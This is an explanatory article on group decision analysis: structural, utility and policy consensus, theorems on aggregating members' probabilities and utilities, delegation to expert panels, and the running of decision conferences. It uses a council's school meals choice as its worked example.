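# Agreeing on Options, Attributes and Model Structure Before Numbers in Group Decision Analysis

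## What does it mean to agree on a decision's structure before its numbers?

Decision analysis is a family of methods for making difficult choices explicit. With an analyst's help, a person or group writes down what they could do, what they want and what might happen, then assigns probabilities and values and compares the options. The methods grew out of decision theory and Bayesian statistics in the 1960s. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (Phillips, 2025) describes cases such as a drug company dividing its research budget, a European regulator timing its approval of influenza vaccines, and a British committee choosing what to do with radioactive waste.

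Much of a group's argument comes before anyone proposes a number. Members who disagree about whether a policy has a one-in-three or a two-in-three chance of working may still agree on which policies to compare, what would count as success, and which factors affect which others. Many analysts seek these agreements before they ask for numbers.

### One decision, taken apart

Warwickshire County Council, in England, has worked with statisticians on a tool for judging policies to reduce household food poverty. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith, 2017) takes from that project a decision small enough to work through by hand. The council may raise the number of pupils eligible for free school meals, lower it, or leave it unchanged. Each of these is an *option* (a *policy* in much of the literature), which is a course of action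 the council could take and wants to compare with others. Local officials and other stakeholders did meet to identify the outcomes that mattered to them, but the three options and all the figures are illustrative.

An *objective* is something the group wants to achieve or avoid, stated in general terms. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (Barons, Fonseca and colleagues, 2020) reports that British councils want to meet their legal duties to central government's satisfaction and, beyond that, to improve residents' lives, especially those of the most disadvantaged. These aims are too broad to score options against, so the group also needs *attributes*, which are measurable quantities that show how far it has achieved its objectives. The Warwickshire meetings produced four headings: health, educational attainment, social cohesion and cost.

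Each heading then needs an exact measure. Barons, Wright and Smith (2018) illustrate this in *Eliciting Probabilistic Judgements for Integrating Decision Support Systems*. The number of people whose diet was poor over the coming year is too vague, but the number treated at specified hospitals, in a specified region and period, for conditions that explicitly include malnutrition would be exact enough.

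Nobody on the council knows what a change in eligibility will do to that figure. A *probability* expresses how strongly someone believes that a given outcome will follow. A *utility function* scores the outcomes themselves, so that better ones get higher scores and the size of the gaps reflects how much the difference matters. Multiplying each outcome's score by its probability and adding up the results gives an option's *expected utility*:

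expected utility of an option = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome under that option × utility of the outcome)

This example uses invented figures for health alone. Malnutrition admissions can fall, hold steady or rise, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the council raises eligibility, the probabilities of those outcomes are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the expected utility on health is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.70. If it changes nothing, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the expected utility is 0.45. If it lowers eligibility, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the expected utility is 0.30. A decision-maker who follows the theory chooses the option with the highest expected utility across all the attributes.

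### What a group can settle without numbers

Phillips sorts the parts of a decision model into five ingredients of structure and five of content. The definitions below paraphrase his, with examples from the council's choice.

| Ingredient | Meaning | In the council's case |
|---|---|---|
| **Structure** | | |
| Objectives | The aims to achieve | Better-fed, healthier children |
| Criteria | Standards for judging whether the aims are met | Malnutrition admissions; exam passes; spending |
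| Options | Courses of action | Raise, lower or leave eligibility |
| Events | Happenings that can affect the aims | A change in food prices |
| Outcomes | The ways in which those happenings affect the aims | Prices jump, creep up or hold steady, and families' diets respond |
| **Content** | | |
| Consequences | The results of those outcomes | Forty more admissions a year, or forty fewer |
| Preference values | How far the consequences achieve the aims | How good forty fewer admissions would be, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
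| Trade-offs | How much of one criterion makes up for less of another | How many exam passes would justify a further £1 million |
| Probabilities | Degrees of belief in the outcomes | A 30 per cent chance that prices jump |
| Risk attitude | How much possible harm is tolerable | Whether to accept a small chance of a large overspend |

Phillips's criteria serve as attributes, and his trade-offs are what other authors call *weights*. Few models need all ten ingredients. He lists structure first because analysts usually build it first, although in practice they go back and forth.

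Experience with one of these models suggests that groups can share a structure even when their numbers differ. In 2010 a group of British experts scored 20 recreational drugs on 16 criteria of harm. Other groups later repeated the exercise in the European Union, Australia and New Zealand. According to Phillips, these groups kept most of the criteria and at least about half of the drugs, and the main differences were in the scores and weights.

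The council can therefore identify what to measure through discussion before anyone says how much a given level of it is worth. Barons, Wright and Smith call it "often unwise" to assign values at that stage, because a group understands its attributes better once it has mapped how the parts of the problem are related.

### Three agreements

In *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015) identify three things a group must agree on.

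*Policy consensus* is agreement on which options to examine. In Warwickshire, that means agreeing to compare only raising eligibility, lowering it and leaving it unchanged, for now. People can agree to examine an option without liking it, so a councillor who would never vote to take meals away from children can still accept that the analysis should cover doing so.

*Utility consensus* is agreement on the attributes and on the family of utility functions, without the weights. Leonelli and colleagues suggest that the council might settle on a weighted sum:

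utility = k₁ × (score for health) + k₂ × (score for attainment) + k₃ × (score for cohesion) + k₄ × (score for cost)

The weights k₁ to k₄ and the curves that turn, say, an exam pass rate into a score are still blank, but the formula already restricts how the attributes can combine. Under a weighted sum, an improvement in exam results adds the same amount to the total whether the pupils are healthy or ill. People can object to that without mentioning a number. Leonelli and Smith (2016), in *Directed expected utility networks*, report that discussions with this project's participants showed the additive form to be "far from ideal", since the value of educational attainment sometimes seemed to depend on health.

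*Structural consensus* is agreement on the variables and on which of them are relevant to which others. For example, the council might agree that once it knows the health figures, exam results would not help it further in predicting what the policy will cost.

### Saying what depends on what

Two quantities X and Y are *conditionally independent* given Z if learning X doesn't change your probabilities for Y once you know Z. In symbols, p(y | x, z) = p(y | z), where the bar means "given".

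Before anyone has seen figures on pupils' health, exam results may well help to forecast cost, because a year of bad results could be a sign of poor health, and poor health could push spending up. If exam results were informative about cost only through what they revealed about health, they no longer help to forecast it once the health figures are known.

A *Bayesian network* is a way of drawing such claims. Each variable is a point, arrows run between some of the points, and no route along the arrows leads back to where it started. Here one arrow runs from health to exam results and another from health to cost. The claim lies in the arrow that is missing, the one between exam results and cost. Because it is missing, the joint probability of all three splits into smaller pieces:

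p(health, exams, cost) = p(health) × p(exams | health) × p(cost | health)

If each variable has five levels, a full table of joint probabilities requires 124 numbers. The network requires 44, with four for health and twenty each for exams and cost. The group has therefore cut the later work by almost two thirds before assessing any probabilities.

The group also doesn't need the vocabulary of probability to agree on structure. Barons, Wright and Smith ask experts whether, if they already knew one quantity, learning a second would help them forecast a third. If the answer is no, the experts have judged the second quantity irrelevant, and that judgement becomes a statement of conditional independence when the group later adds probabilities to the graph.

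These judgements are substantive, and reasonable people make them differently. The published versions of the school meals case differ in structure. In the Warwickshire version, Leonelli and colleagues let cost depend on health and link educational attainment directly to social cohesion. In a national version of the same choice, Leonelli and Smith treat cost as independent of everything else, and attainment and cohesion as independent of each other once health is known. With illustrative figures, raising eligibility ranks first in both versions, leaving it unchanged second and lowering it third. The expected utilities are 1.87, 0.62 and 0.51 in the Warwickshire version with a weighted sum, and 0.29, 0.21 and 0.19 in the national one. The scales differ, so only the order can be compared, and because the researchers supplied the figures themselves, the matching order is little evidence about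 school meals.

### Relation, function and number

The practice of drawing a decision before quantifying it is about fifty years old. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the *influence diagram* to the mid-1970s and recall that it replaced the awkward use of several kinds of tree. An influence diagram is roughly a Bayesian network with extra nodes for the decision and for the value of the result.

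Howard and Matheson separated three levels at which people can specify such a diagram. At the level of *relation*, people say only that profit depends on revenue and cost. At the level of *function*, they say that profit is revenue minus cost. At the level of *number*, they put in the amounts. In the school meals case, an arrow from health to attainment is a relation. Leonelli and Smith move to function when they assume that attainment is normally distributed around a straight-line function of health. The slope of the line and the spread around it are numbers.

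On this view, "structure before numbers" covers two slightly different stopping points. Structural consensus can stop at relation, where people agree only on which variables matter to which. Utility consensus has to go on to function, because choosing a family of utility functions already involves assuming how scores combine. That may be part of why the weighted sum ran into trouble in Warwickshire, since people have to agree on more to accept a weighted sum than to accept a list of attributes.

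In the early 1980s Phillips added a working standard for when to stop building a model. The model is *requisite* when its form and content are sufficient to resolve the problem at hand. The three consensuses came later, from work on larger problems. Smith and colleagues had in mind nuclear accidents and food poverty, where separate panels of experts each handle one part of the system and a computer tool has to combine their outputs into one score per option. They stated the agreements formally and treated them together as *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone shares these qualitative beliefs, everyone knows that everyone shares them, and so on.

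### What remains open

A group can agree on the options, attributes and model structure and still differ on every weight and probability. It also has to agree separately on whose probabilities to use.

The differences can matter a great deal. Suppose the invented health scores are still 0.70, 0.45 and 0.30, and the only other attribute is cost, which scores 0 for raising eligibility, 0.8 for leaving it and 1 for lowering it. Three councillors accept the same options, attributes, weighted sum and probabilities, and differ only in how much of the total weight they give to health.

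| Weight on health | Raise | Leave unchanged | Lower | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.625 | 0.650 | Lower |
| 0.7 | 0.490 | 0.555 | 0.510 | Leave unchanged |
| 0.8 | 0.560 | 0.520 | 0.440 | Raise |

Each of them favours a different option, but because they share a structure, they can now argue about one number, the weight on health. Lowering is best when health has less than about 0.57 of the weight, raising is best when it has more than about 0.76, and leaving things alone is best in between.

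Sometimes the remaining disagreements don't affect the decision. Phillips describes a British manufacturer whose board had turned down a safer version of its best-selling product 11 times in 11 months. He and the managing director laid out the choice as a tree of decisions and uncertain events with 50 paths. The new product had an expected value of £81.6 million and the old one £77.2 million, close enough that changing a few inputs could reverse the order. Three board members each disputed some of the probabilities. When the group tested their objections in the model, the old product came out ahead only if all three members were right, which nobody on the board believed. The board approved the new product without ever agreeing on the inputs.

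## When can a group act as a single decision-maker?

Unlike the manufacturer's board, many groups disagree in ways that would change the ranking of their options. To rank the options by expected utility, such a group needs one probability for each event and one score for each outcome, but its members may give different numbers. Averaging those numbers gives the group single values, but it can produce a choice that no member wanted.

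### Two members who agree for opposite reasons

Two committee members are deciding whether to act. Doing nothing scores 0 for both. The value of acting depends on whether an event E happens.

| | Probability of E | Score for acting if E happens | Score for acting if not | Expected utility of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

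Member 1 expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from acting. Member 2 expects the same, with the probabilities and scores for E and not-E swapped, so both want to act. But if the committee averages their probabilities and scores, acting has an expected score of −2 and the committee does nothing. This would be true for any probability of E, because the averaged score is −2 whether or not E happens.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Each scores winning at +1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. Each will therefore fight if he is more than five-sixths sure that he will win, though they can't both be right to be that sure.

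Unequal weights help only if they are extreme. Suppose the committee gives weight w to member 1's scores and 1 − w to member 2's, and settles on probability p for E. The expected utility of acting is then

3 × (2w − 1) × (2p − 1) − 2

which is positive only if w and p are both close to 1 or both close to 0. Even a committee that takes over member 1's probability of 0.9 will act only if it also gives member 1's scores more than 0.917 of the weight. The requirement gets stricter as the possible loss grows.

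| Possible loss | What each member expects from acting | Weight that member 1's scores must exceed, with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.917 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.969 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.986 |
| 8.9 | 0.01 | 0.999 |

Both members still want to act at any loss below 9, and the weight approaches 1 as the loss approaches 9. If the committee's probability has to lie between its members' own, the committee can follow their shared preference in every such case only by adopting one member's beliefs and scores completely.

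### What the theorems rule out

Economists and statisticians have proved general versions of this result. All of these versions assume that the group ranks options by expected utility, as a single person would. They also assume a *unanimity condition*, which economists call the Pareto principle. Under this condition, if every member prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, looked for a procedure that would turn any set of members' views into a group view. They required the group's probabilities to depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities. They also required the group to adopt a belief when all members hold the same one, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They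 proved that only dictatorial procedures for beliefs meet these conditions, in which one member's probabilities become the group's whatever the others think.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish dropped the assumption of separate procedures in 1989 and considered two people with fixed views. If the two differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, the only expected-utility rankings that keep every strict preference they share are their own two. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), the three statisticians let an outcome's utility depend on which event had occurred. They found that a compromise was still possible only under very restrictive conditions, provided an analyst could tell the utilities and probabilities apart.

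Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993, journal version 1995) extended the problem to groups of any size. It assumed that each member, and the group, satisfies Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, and so chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. It also assumed that members differ enough that nobody's probabilities or utilities are a blend of other members'. If the group has to follow its members' strict preferences only when they are unanimous, some member dictates the group's probabilities or its utilities. A stronger unanimity condition requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever at least one member strictly prefers it and no member prefers the alternative. This rules out dictators too, because the group would be indifferent whenever the dictator was, so no group ranking meets all the conditions.

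These results depend on members disagreeing about probabilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members'. Harsanyi's options were lotteries with stated odds, which, as Gilboa and colleagues point out, presupposes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

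The three councillors in the school meals example meet that condition because they differ only in the weight they give to health. If the council counts their utility functions equally, the result is another weighted sum of health and cost, with a weight of about 0.67 on health, and the council leaves eligibility unchanged. Harsanyi's theorem establishes that people who differ only in their values can form a coherent group without a dictator, but it doesn't establish whether the council should count the councillors equally.

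Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem of 1951 concerns a different problem. He wanted one rule that would work for every combination of people's rankings, using only those rankings and no information about probabilities or strength of preference.

### Refusing to follow some unanimous preferences

One way to avoid the impossibility is to deny that the committee has to do what both its members want. Gilboa and colleagues limit the unanimity condition to options for which all the members agree on the probability of every outcome. They prove that the group's probabilities and its utility function are then both weighted sums of the members' own. In the two-person example, the members disagree about E, so the condition doesn't apply to acting and the committee may decline to act. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the gentlemen's agreement can't justify the duel, not that the duel is wrong.

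Philippe Mongin had given the argument for this in 1997, in a paper later published in a journal as *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015). He imagines a poor country with old traditions, whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Half of them are glad because they expect the bridge to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The other half love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin calls their agreement *spurious unanimity*. The two arguments for the bridge contradict each other, and the number of people who support it doesn't make either argument stronger.

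Such cases are common in theory. Mongin shows that, under Savage's axioms, if two people hold different probabilities and rank one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) adds a case in which expert advisers all put the same value on an option but reach it from very different beliefs. A decision-maker may reasonably take that divergence as a reason to doubt the value and choose something safer.

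The drawback is that a group may overrule all of its members. Overruling them seems defensible in the two-person example, because whatever happens, one member will gain 1 and the other will lose 5. It is harder to defend when the members are risking only their own money and understand that they disagree. A council spends other people's money, so it has less reason to act on an agreement that results from a coincidence of errors.

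Mongin also gives a reason to distrust agreement on the probabilities themselves. Suppose one in ten balls in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Let E be the event that both draw white or neither does. Anyone who has drawn a white ball gives E a probability of 0.1, since the other person would have to draw white as well. If both report 0.1, every weighted average of their reports is 0.1. But an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white, which makes E certain.

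The two people would work it out too if they heard each other's figures. This suggests that a group could reach a single probability by talking, and Robert Aumann proved a supporting result in 1976. If two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. In *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) examined how much reasoning this takes when people in a network hear only some of the others. They proved that the calculation is NP-hard in the worst case, which is strong evidence that no practical method can always do it. In their hard cases, people must infer what others they can't hear have learned, so a discussion in one room should be easier. The more serious obstacle is that Aumann's result requires people to start with the same probabilities, and an economist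 and a nutritionist may not.

### Changing how beliefs and values combine

The group could instead add up its members' own expected utilities. In the example, that gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the committee acts, as both members wish. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, credits Chambers and Hayashi (2006) with showing that a group can respect every unanimous preference if the value it puts on an outcome may vary with events. The sum allows this variation, since member 1's score counts nine times as much as member 2's if E happens and one ninth as much if it doesn't. But the committee no longer has a probability for E that it can separate from its values, so it couldn't ask a specialist to improve its estimate of E.

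Dietrich keeps probabilities and values apart, but combines the probabilities in a new way. He is concerned with what happens when the group learns something. Under *Bayes' rule*, a person who has ruled out some possibilities deletes them and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Dietrich uses another duel to show that ordinary averaging of probabilities is inconsistent with this rule. Gentleman 1 scores winning at 1 and losing at −5, while gentleman 2 scores winning at 1 and losing at 0, so on average a win for gentleman 1 scores 0.5 and a win for gentleman 2 scores −2. Gentleman 1 wins only if he is the stronger.

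| | 1 is stronger | 2 is stronger | 2 has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Geometric average | 0.504 | 0.122 | 0.374 |

Both men then learn that gentleman 2 has no better weapon. Whether they should fight now depends on whether they average their probabilities before or after updating on this news. If they take the ordinary average first and then update it by Bayes' rule, the two remaining possibilities have probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. The duel scores about +0.08, so they should fight. If each man updates first and they then average the results, the probabilities are 0.72 and 0.28 and the duel scores −0.19, so they should not fight.

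A *geometric average* avoids this. The pair multiply their two probabilities for each possibility, take the square root and rescale the results so they add up to 1. Either order then gives about 0.80 and 0.20, and a score of +0.01. Leaving aside problems with exactly two possible states, Dietrich proves that only one kind of rule lets a group maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule, respond smoothly to its members' views and satisfy a minimal unanimity condition. That kind of rule adds utilities and combines probabilities geometrically.

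Leonelli (2015) notes in *Bayesian Decision Support in Complex Modular Systems* that if the rule doesn't depend on order, experts needn't meet again every time new data arrive, and nobody can gain influence by holding evidence back until after the averaging.

Dietrich's minimal condition requires the group to follow its members' agreements only when they share all their probabilities. He thinks Gilboa and colleagues' limit is too loose, because people can agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. For instance, two people may both be sure that Brexit would harm the British economy. One believes that government advisers predicted harm and were right, and the other believes that they predicted no harm and were wrong. Under Dietrich's condition, the group doesn't have to follow such agreements, but it may also ignore some sound ones.

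Geometric averaging has other drawbacks. It turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.5, so the committee in the first example still ends up at −2. Any member whose probabilities carry weight can rule out a possibility for the whole group by giving it a probability of zero. The result also depends on how finely the group has divided up the possibilities. If the duellists merge the two ways in which gentleman 2 can win, the geometric probability that gentleman 1 wins falls from 0.504 to 0.5, even though no one's beliefs about the duel have changed.

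Averaging can also destroy structure that the members agreed on. Suppose two people both treat events E and F as independent, but one gives each event a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1. The ordinary average of their probabilities that both events occur is (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.41, whereas independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A geometric average preserves independence in this case, but Leonelli reports a proof by Pennock and Wellman that no averaging rule preserves every independence that a Bayesian network can express. A group that has just spent two days agreeing on a network therefore has a strong reason to look for an alternative to averaging.

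More recent work has tried letting the group hold a range of probabilities, so that it can leave some options unranked. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds to the usual unanimity condition a requirement that the group rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does. A group can then respect all its members only if they share a single set of probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers members who are themselves unsure which probabilities to use. Respecting all of them is again impossible if one member's most plausible belief differs even slightly from the others'. The more flexible models therefore lead back to Harsanyi's assumption of shared probabilities.

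### Delegation

Groups can try to make that assumption true. Suppose both committee members accept that a panel of specialists knows more about E than they do, and adopt the panel's probability p in place of their own. Member 1 now expects 6p − 5 from acting, and member 2 expects 1 − 6p. These always add up to −4, so they can't both be positive.

| Panel's probability of E | Member 1 expects | Member 2 expects |
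|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.9 | +0.4 | −4.4 |

The two members no longer both favour acting, whatever value of p the panel supplies. If p is between one-sixth and five-sixths, both prefer to do nothing, now for the same reason. If p is outside that range, they disagree, but only about values, and Harsanyi's theorem gives the form a compromise must take.

Under *delegation*, every member adopts the designated experts' probabilities for the variables those experts cover. Barons and colleagues report a formal result in its favour, showing that if people outside a field are prepared to adopt its panel's beliefs as their own, they should leave the reasoning about that field to the panel.

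Delegation looks much like the dictatorship over beliefs that Hylland and Zeckhauser found, since everyone adopts one source's probabilities. But the members have agreed to it, and the panel decides nothing about values. Different panels can also cover different subjects, with nutritionists supplying figures on health and economists figures on prices. Both members wanted to act before they consulted the panel, but if it reports 0.5, they will no longer want to. Delegation then overrides a unanimous preference, as averaging did, but this time the members have grounds for changing their minds.

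The specialists may also disagree with one another, so part of the original problem remains, but it is easier because the panel has to agree only on probabilities. Mongin found that weighted averages of probabilities satisfy the unanimity condition when no utilities are involved. According to Leonelli, the most common method in practice is to weight experts by how well they have forecast a set of test quantities. Mongin's urn example still shows why the panel's members should exchange their evidence before anyone averages their conclusions.

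Panels also have to avoid contradicting each other. Smith and colleagues give the example of oil prices and weather, which affect food production, food transport and families' ability to reach the shops. If a different panel covers each of these three areas and uses its own forecast of oil prices, the combined system is incoherent, however expert the panels are, so the group needs one source for each variable.

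A panel may have to leave out evidence it finds convincing. Smith and colleagues imagine an unpublished study which strongly suggests that common predictions of extra cancers after Chernobyl were exaggerated. The relevant panel might be persuaded but still keep the study out of the shared system, because other scientists haven't yet accepted it and the group couldn't defend relying on it. The probabilities everyone adopts may then differ from what the best-informed people think.

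### Conditions for acting as one

Barons and colleagues list four things that have to hold before a group can use a system of this kind.

1. The members largely want to work together constructively, and strive to act as a single unit with a common goal.
2. They agree on the structure of the utility function.
3. They agree on a general description of how the process develops, for example as a Bayesian network that extends over time.
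4. They agree on who is expert about what, and adopt those experts' beliefs.

The Warwickshire project broadly met the condition of working together. All the officers agreed that food poverty required action, but this would draw on several departments' budgets, so they still had to negotiate. For the wider British food system, Barons and colleagues found that the expert panels largely matched existing bodies. For example, the Office for National Statistics publishes the figures on household income, and the Bank of England publishes those on access to credit. Where such bodies exist, a group may agree fairly easily on who the experts are. Some public health bodies work more like courts, with advocates for and against each policy, and in those cases the system can support only one side's case.

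The list mixes facts about a group with commitments the group makes. Whether the officers care about food poverty is a fact that a facilitator can discover, but asking for a show of hands can't make them care. Striving to act as one unit is closer to a promise, which the officers can make even though their departments compete for money.

Agreement on the utility structure can include both reports of what members value and concessions. A councillor who says that good exam results matter more when children are healthy is reporting what she values. If she accepts a plain weighted sum anyway so that the work can go on, she is making a concession that she may want to withdraw when she sees the ranking.

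The description of the process is a claim about the world, so the members' agreement doesn't make it true. A council can commit itself to using a network in which cost depends on health, even if cost doesn't actually depend on health. If the network is wrong, a unanimous group will consistently calculate the wrong expected utilities.

Whether a panel forecasts well is also a matter of fact, but its number has to be adopted by the members, who can do so more or less sincerely. Suppose the panel in the two-person example reports 0.5, and the two members promise to use that figure but privately keep their old beliefs. In the official analysis, acting is worth −2 to each of them. Privately, each still expects +0.4, so both have a reason to break the promise, and the same reason to break it together. If they have really changed their minds, neither wants to act, and the agreement holds without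 any effort. Delegation by promise alone is therefore weakest in the cases of spurious unanimity that it is supposed to remove.

Real groups presumably fall in between. Members of a council may defer to a panel on subjects they know little about, and merely go along with it on subjects they have strong opinions about. A facilitator could find out which they are doing by asking members whether they would still use the panel's figure if it reversed their preferred ranking.

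### Who holds the group's beliefs?

Once the panels have supplied their figures, the probabilities in the system may not match any one person's full set of beliefs. Smith and colleagues assign them to a *supraBayesian*, an imagined single decision-maker who holds the beliefs and values attributed to the whole group. They call her the "implicit (albeit virtual) owner" of the beliefs in the system.

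An imagined owner of all the probabilities is useful partly because the models can be so large. A full model of a nuclear accident or a national food supply could involve hundreds of thousands of variables, and Smith and colleagues argue that no real decision-making body could credibly own all the probabilities. With an imagined owner, they can ask whether one person could accept every panel's statements without contradiction and use them to calculate an expected utility for each option. They make this question precise with formal tests they call adequacy and soundness.

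The supraBayesian, who sees all the evidence, can also expose mistakes in combining it. Smith and colleagues describe two panels with data from the same sample of 100 items. One panel studies whether food has become contaminated, and the other studies a second factor that has to coincide with contamination before the public is exposed. Each panel looks only at its own totals and arrives at a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the two gives a 0.25 chance of exposure. The supraBayesian would see from the whole table that the two things occurred together in only 5 of the 100 items, and would put the chance at about 0.05. Neither panel made an error in its own work, so the mistake shows up only when the combined result is compared with the supraBayesian's.

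Simon French, a decision analyst who worked with Smith on support for nuclear emergencies, doubts that groups have beliefs at all. On that view, only people have beliefs, and a group has procedures that turn its members' judgements into a choice. The two-person example can support him, because the committee's probability of 0.5 comes only from averaging and neither member finds it remotely plausible.

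Leonelli takes from French a distinction that helps show where the disagreement lies. In the expert problem, one person is responsible for the decision and consults several specialists, while in the group decision problem the members are jointly responsible. A minister with a scientific committee faces the expert problem. She can treat the specialists' opinions as evidence and update her own probabilities, so the resulting beliefs belong to a real person. When a council votes, there is no such person, and the supraBayesian has to stand in for her.

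Dietrich proves that a group could satisfy every formal requirement of rationality by following a certain rule. He doesn't show that any actual committee follows the rule, or that a committee that did would believe anything, so his proof doesn't necessarily answer French.

If French is right, holding conflicting probabilities is an error of reasoning for one person but not for a council whose members disagree, so the council needs some other reason to want coherence. Dietrich's reason is that a group that revises its views inconsistently can't keep to its plans, and others can exploit it through a series of bets that it is bound to lose. Smith and colleagues argue that a public body has to be able to explain its choice to an auditor or regulator, and a coherent system gives it a single explanation that it can defend.

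Neither reason requires the supraBayesian to exist, but both apply only to people who have accepted the arrangement. If an election replaces half the council, the new councillors won't have agreed to the attributes, the network or the panels, so the old figures won't yet represent their views.

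## How does a decision conference work?

A *decision conference* is an established meeting format in which the people concerned build a decision model together, typically over two or three days. A facilitator leads the discussion while an analyst enters the group's judgements into a computer and projects the results for the group. According to *Revolutionising decision-making in complex multi-stakeholder contexts*, the London School of Economics' account of its own work on the method, participants bring no prepared presentations and follow no fixed agenda.

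### From an elevator company to the London School of Economics

In the late 1970s Cameron Peterson was technical director of Decisions and Designs, a consulting firm in the Washington area. He expected the managing director of Westinghouse's elevator division to bring a small top team to a workshop. As Phillips tells it in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, the director brought about 20 managers instead. Peterson worked with all of them for three days, and his firm's report writers wrote up the results in the evenings. On the last day, after everyone had agreed with the results, each manager received a copy of the report.

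When the managers disputed an input, Peterson could change it and show them whether the result changed too. This technique, called *sensitivity analysis*, helped them agree on results even when they still disagreed about some inputs.

Phillips and his colleagues introduced a simpler version at LSE in 1981. In 1984 International Computers Ltd (ICL), then Britain's largest computer company, signed a five-year agreement with LSE to develop it. The partners trained facilitators in methods from the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for the study of groups. They also built a special room with a round table, whiteboards and screens, and almost no visible computers. Humphreys and Wisudha (1990), in *Techniques and Tools Providing Strategic Decision Support*, report that LSE and ICL staff had by then run about 150 conferences, and Peterson more than 200 for Westinghouse alone. LSE says its researchers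 created the approach, but Phillips credits Peterson. The method is still in use, and *Handbook of Decision Analysis* (Parnell, Bresnick and colleagues, 2025) has an appendix on it.

### Before the meeting

Humphreys and Wisudha reprint Phillips's account of a conference at a company that made a leading women's shampoo. Head office had told the managing director that his company spent far more on advertising the shampoo than its sister companies in other countries. He thought local conditions justified the spending, most of which went on television. He had no time to test this by cutting the advertising in one region, so he called a decision conference.

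Before a conference, the facilitator meets the client, who is usually the manager responsible for the problem. They agree on what the problem seems to be, whether a conference would help, what it should achieve and who should attend. The facilitator mostly asks questions, such as what the client is uneasy about and how earlier attempts to deal with the problem turned out.

The client's description of the problem affects who takes part. Rouwette and Franco (2024), in *Engaged Decision Making*, warn that if the description is too narrow, some people will think there is no problem, or that it isn't theirs, and the group will lose their knowledge. Together, the participants should cover all the main perspectives. British conferences usually had 6 to 12 people. The shampoo company's director invited his marketing, distribution and production managers, several supporting staff, and representatives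 of his two advertising agencies.

The client then sends everyone a *calling note* with the time and place, the purpose of the meeting, its likely stages, and the information and experience that participants should think about beforehand. The client and facilitator have agreed on this purpose, but the rest of the group may still change it. The shampoo managers arrived intending to justify what they already spent on advertising.

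### Agreeing on the problem

The facilitator starts by asking what issues the participants want to deal with, then mainly listens. The LSE researchers found that senior managers had no shared technical language for discussing strategy, though they had expected one like the language accountants use to discuss accounts. Even managers in the same company had no agreed meanings for words such as "objective", "option" and "strategy".

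The group has to agree on some vocabulary before it can agree on anything else. The facilitator asks people what they mean, repeats back what they seem to have said, and summarises often so that others can object. Phillips gives the example of "risk". Decision analysts usually use the word to mean the probability of something happening, while people in healthcare often use it to mean only the probability of harm.

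The group also has to agree on what it is deciding. At another conference, a management team began by suggesting that its decision was when to launch a new product. After a long discussion, it redefined the decision as how to brand and position the product, with the launch date as one part of that.

In the shampoo case, the facilitator asked what the managers would do with the money if they did cut television advertising. They had been thinking only about the size of the advertising budget, so the question led them to discuss alternatives. They eventually agreed on six options:

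- carry on as before
- turn the product into a family shampoo
- give away more free samples
- add new hair products
- develop a prestigious, high-quality product
- improve distribution of the existing shampoo

Phillips calls the managers' original approach the *single-option fallacy*. People list the pros and cons of one option and reject it if the cons outweigh the pros, without checking whether the alternative is even worse.

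### Building the model on screen

Once the group has described its problem, the facilitator chooses a general form for the model. LSE most often used two forms. An *evaluation model* compares a few options against many objectives, and a *resource allocation model* is used to find the best way to divide a limited budget among many possible uses.

The shampoo group started with an evaluation model. The facilitator used the managers' arguments about the six options to draw a *value tree*, a diagram that breaks broad objectives down into attributes. The tree had three attributes for costs and eight for benefits, with the benefits grouped under growth, market leadership, profitability and flexibility. The managers agreed on the tree before they scored anything.

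They then gave the best option on each attribute 100 and the worst 0, and placed the others in between. These are their scores for the two profitability attributes:

| Option | Short-term profit (weight 80) | Long-term profit (weight 100) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Family shampoo | 90 | 60 | 73 |
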